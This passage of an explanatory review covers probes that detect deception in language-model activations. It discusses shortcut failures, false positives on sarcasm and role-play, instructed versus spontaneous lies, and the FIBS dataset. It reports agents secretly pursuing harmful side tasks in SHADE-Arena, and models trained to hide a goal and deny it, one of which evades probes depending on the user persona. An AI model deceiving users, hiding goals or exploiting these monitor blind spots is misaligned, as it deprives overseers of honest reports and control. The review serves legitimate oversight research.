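- **Likelihood (100 true and 100 false answers):** the user runs a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and the model sees many earlier rounds with wrong answers. The false answer was more likely than the true one in every pair.
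- **Persona belief (100 and 100):** the prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance (200 and 200):** the prompt asks for a sum and requires the answer in, say, square brackets. The correct answer, (13), has the wrong brackets, and the incorrect one, [11], has the right ones.

The study tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and one new probe. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

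| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
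| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
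| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most earlier probes did well when the prompts differed, but several did much worse when both answers followed the persona prompt. The mismatch between prompt and answer does not seem to be the cause, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt.

The compliance results are the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because (13) is not a lie under any definition. A probe that ignored truth would score about 0.5, but most of these scored below 0.2, so something else must have made them systematically wrong. When the training statements were in a chat, the user had asked for a fact, so every false statement also broke the instruction, which could explain the low scores. But the version without a chat format had no instructions in its training data and still scored 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues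 suspect that dishonesty and disobedience are linked in the language model's activations, in which case a probe can learn the shortcut even if its training examples never vary in compliance.

The effect also depends on the language model. On the compliance test, the DolusChat probe scored 0.032 with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three challenge sets but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The three cues therefore cannot explain all the failures, as the researchers acknowledge.

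### Adding true answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on the true and false statements in a chat, plus questions with instructions that require a wrong answer. One prompt contains an instruction to always answer "No", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The honest class now contains answers that are unlikely and disobedient, so likelihood and obedience separate the classes less well than before.

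Changing only this part of the data raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score with a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975.

The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove that cue. The persona results are stronger evidence, although the true answer also goes against the system prompt in those tests. The probe did not always score highest. With Gemma 3 and a shared persona prompt, it scored 0.900, while DolusChat scored 0.934. The probe scored only 0.693 for the British wizard in that test. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about some fictional worlds that facts about those worlds have become entangled with facts about the real one.

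### Sarcasm, games and rehearsed lines

The persona tests measure whether probes miss falsehoods. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite, whether probes flag deception when nobody is trying to deceive. They applied two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play, to answers they had labelled honest.

In some tests, the model said false things openly, through sarcasm or in a game of "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it played a character with limited knowledge, such as a 14th-century farmer or an alien new to Earth. In the rest, it repeated deceptive lines from the role-play data as part of a harmless task, such as reciting a student's false excuse as an actor in rehearsal, or paraphrasing or translating such a line.

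Both probes had false-positive rates between 87% and 100% on the sarcasm, game, recital and counterfactual tests, and below 36% on the alien, paraphrase and translation tests. On the medieval farmer test, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%.

The recital result is hard to defend, because an actor who reads a line makes no claim. It suggests that the probes respond to the role-play or to the deceptive content of the line. Content alone does not seem to be enough to trigger them, since the translations have much the same content. But the model also added neutral comments about its translations, and the researchers averaged scores over the whole response, which may have weakened the signal. The low rate for the alien is not reassuring either, because in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no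 falsehood to detect.

These tests contain no lies, so they do not show whether real lies would score even higher. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold for other probes or models.

### When the same answer gets opposite labels

The medieval farmer counted as honest in this test, but von Klinski and colleagues labelled a medieval physician's false answers as lies. They compare an answer with what the model would say as the ordinary assistant, whatever role it is playing, because a false medical claim can harm a reader whether or not the model meant to deceive. Gupta and colleagues count a falsehood as honest if it comes from a character's ignorance. The role-play probe's 96% is therefore a failure under Gupta's definition, though it would be a success under von Klinski's.

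The quiz in the likelihood test raises the same problem. The user openly rewards wrong answers, much as in "Wrong Answers Only", where Gupta and colleagues treat a false answer as a legitimate move. A probe that perfectly detected the intention to deceive would not be expected to separate the quiz's true and false answers, so a score near 0.5 would not be a fault. The new probe, however, learned to flag false answers even when the prompt required them. It is better described as a falsehood detector, and would probably flag sarcasm and games too, though von Klinski and colleagues did not test this.

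Developers have to decide what they want to detect before they can label such cases, so better negatives cannot settle them. A service that warns readers about false medical advice would want to flag the physician, but someone investigating whether a model deceives its users probably would not.

### Several kinds of deception

Probes may also transfer poorly because deception takes several forms and no single probe can detect them all, according to Natarajan and colleagues. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. The figures were similar for Llama 3.3 70B.

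They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But the formula predicts this result even if the probes capture no intention. Only the instruction differs between the classes, so changing it changes what the probes should learn, while changing the statements affects both classes equally.

The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and exaggeration, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The probe trained with the original instruction pair had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, selected on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the test results, which inflates the score.

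Two further experiments show that not all of the gain was luck. In the first, the probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a randomly chosen probe. The second used a generated test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of them, compared with three expected from random ranking. But the test prompts asked for the same behaviour as the training instructions, in different words, so the probes may have been responding partly to the request.

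The largest gain came on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The original probe scored 0.374, and the best of the 16 scored 0.697. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company, and the original probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The researchers suggest that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role requires a lie. This looks very much like the compliance shortcut. An unfamiliar kind of deception would more likely produce a score near 0.5 than one well below it.

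Probes trained on each dataset's own examples had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate the classes. But each probe could also use any cue specific to its dataset, as the detectors of malicious prompts could in cross-validation.

### What an instructed lie represents

Most researchers would like to detect lies that a model tells without being asked, but instructed lies are much easier to collect as positive examples. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed examples, the model was told to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous examples, the model was given a situation with an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether its answer was deceptive.

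| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers. The last figure is for the best choice of tokens.)

Instructed and spontaneous deception evidently have something in common, but the probe learned less from instructed examples. The difference was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. The probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. The probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly identified at least 92% of each class in the instructed data.

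One reason may be that an instruction to deceive appears before the model answers, so a probe trained on instructed examples can use the instruction itself. In the spontaneous data, a probe that read only the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely above chance, so detection depended on the answer. Luikham also suggests that the judge's imperfect labels may have made the probe trained on spontaneous data less dependent on details of that data.

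Luikham then added the difference between instructed deceptive and honest activations to the model's activations while it answered the spontaneous prompts. The average fabrication score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 6.2 to 84.8. The instructed examples therefore contain something that can cause deception, but it could be a representation of having been told to deceive, which would also make the model deceive.

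### FIBS and its controls

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve the problem with more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. They avoided the question of intent by labelling only whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training data, earlier text in the conversation or common knowledge establishes the truth.

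Most of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The label then depends on both the first answer and the reply:

| First answer | Reply to the question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "Yes" | Honest |
| Truthful | "No" | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | "No" | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own. The researchers also balanced the classes and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

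In 18% of the transcripts, from five of the groups, language models wrote the final reply, often under pressure to lie. A probe might learn to tell a model's own writing from inserted text, so Hollinsworth and colleagues supplemented these groups with replies that the model had not written. This cue could hardly have mattered for most of the models they tested, because FIBS contains nothing those models wrote. The likelihood of the text could still differ between the classes.

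The researchers list other limits. Most of the transcripts come from simple, artificial situations, and only 5.5% include the model's reasoning. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

The probes nevertheless transferred well to agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In SHADE-Arena, some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden harmful task alongside the user's task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes". The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning.

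The choice of negatives makes this result more convincing. The negatives included steps from honest agents and steps that a sabotaging agent took before it began the hidden task. The sabotaging agent already had its secret instructions during those earlier steps, so a probe that recognised only the instructions would have flagged them too. Performance was still improving with more data when the researchers reached the full training set.

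They also tested eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to separate these denials from true denials of goals the model did not have. AUCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.63, 0.81 and 0.83 for the others. A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did equally well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the most complex probes.

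One of the eight models steered users towards a fictional cloud provider if the prompt described them as business customers, and otherwise behaved normally. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free service. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. On that view, the probe was right to accept the denials, but if a belief belongs to the model as a whole, the probe missed 98% of the lies to free users. They warn that, either way, a probe used to inspect a model before release may find nothing if the harmful persona is inactive during the test.
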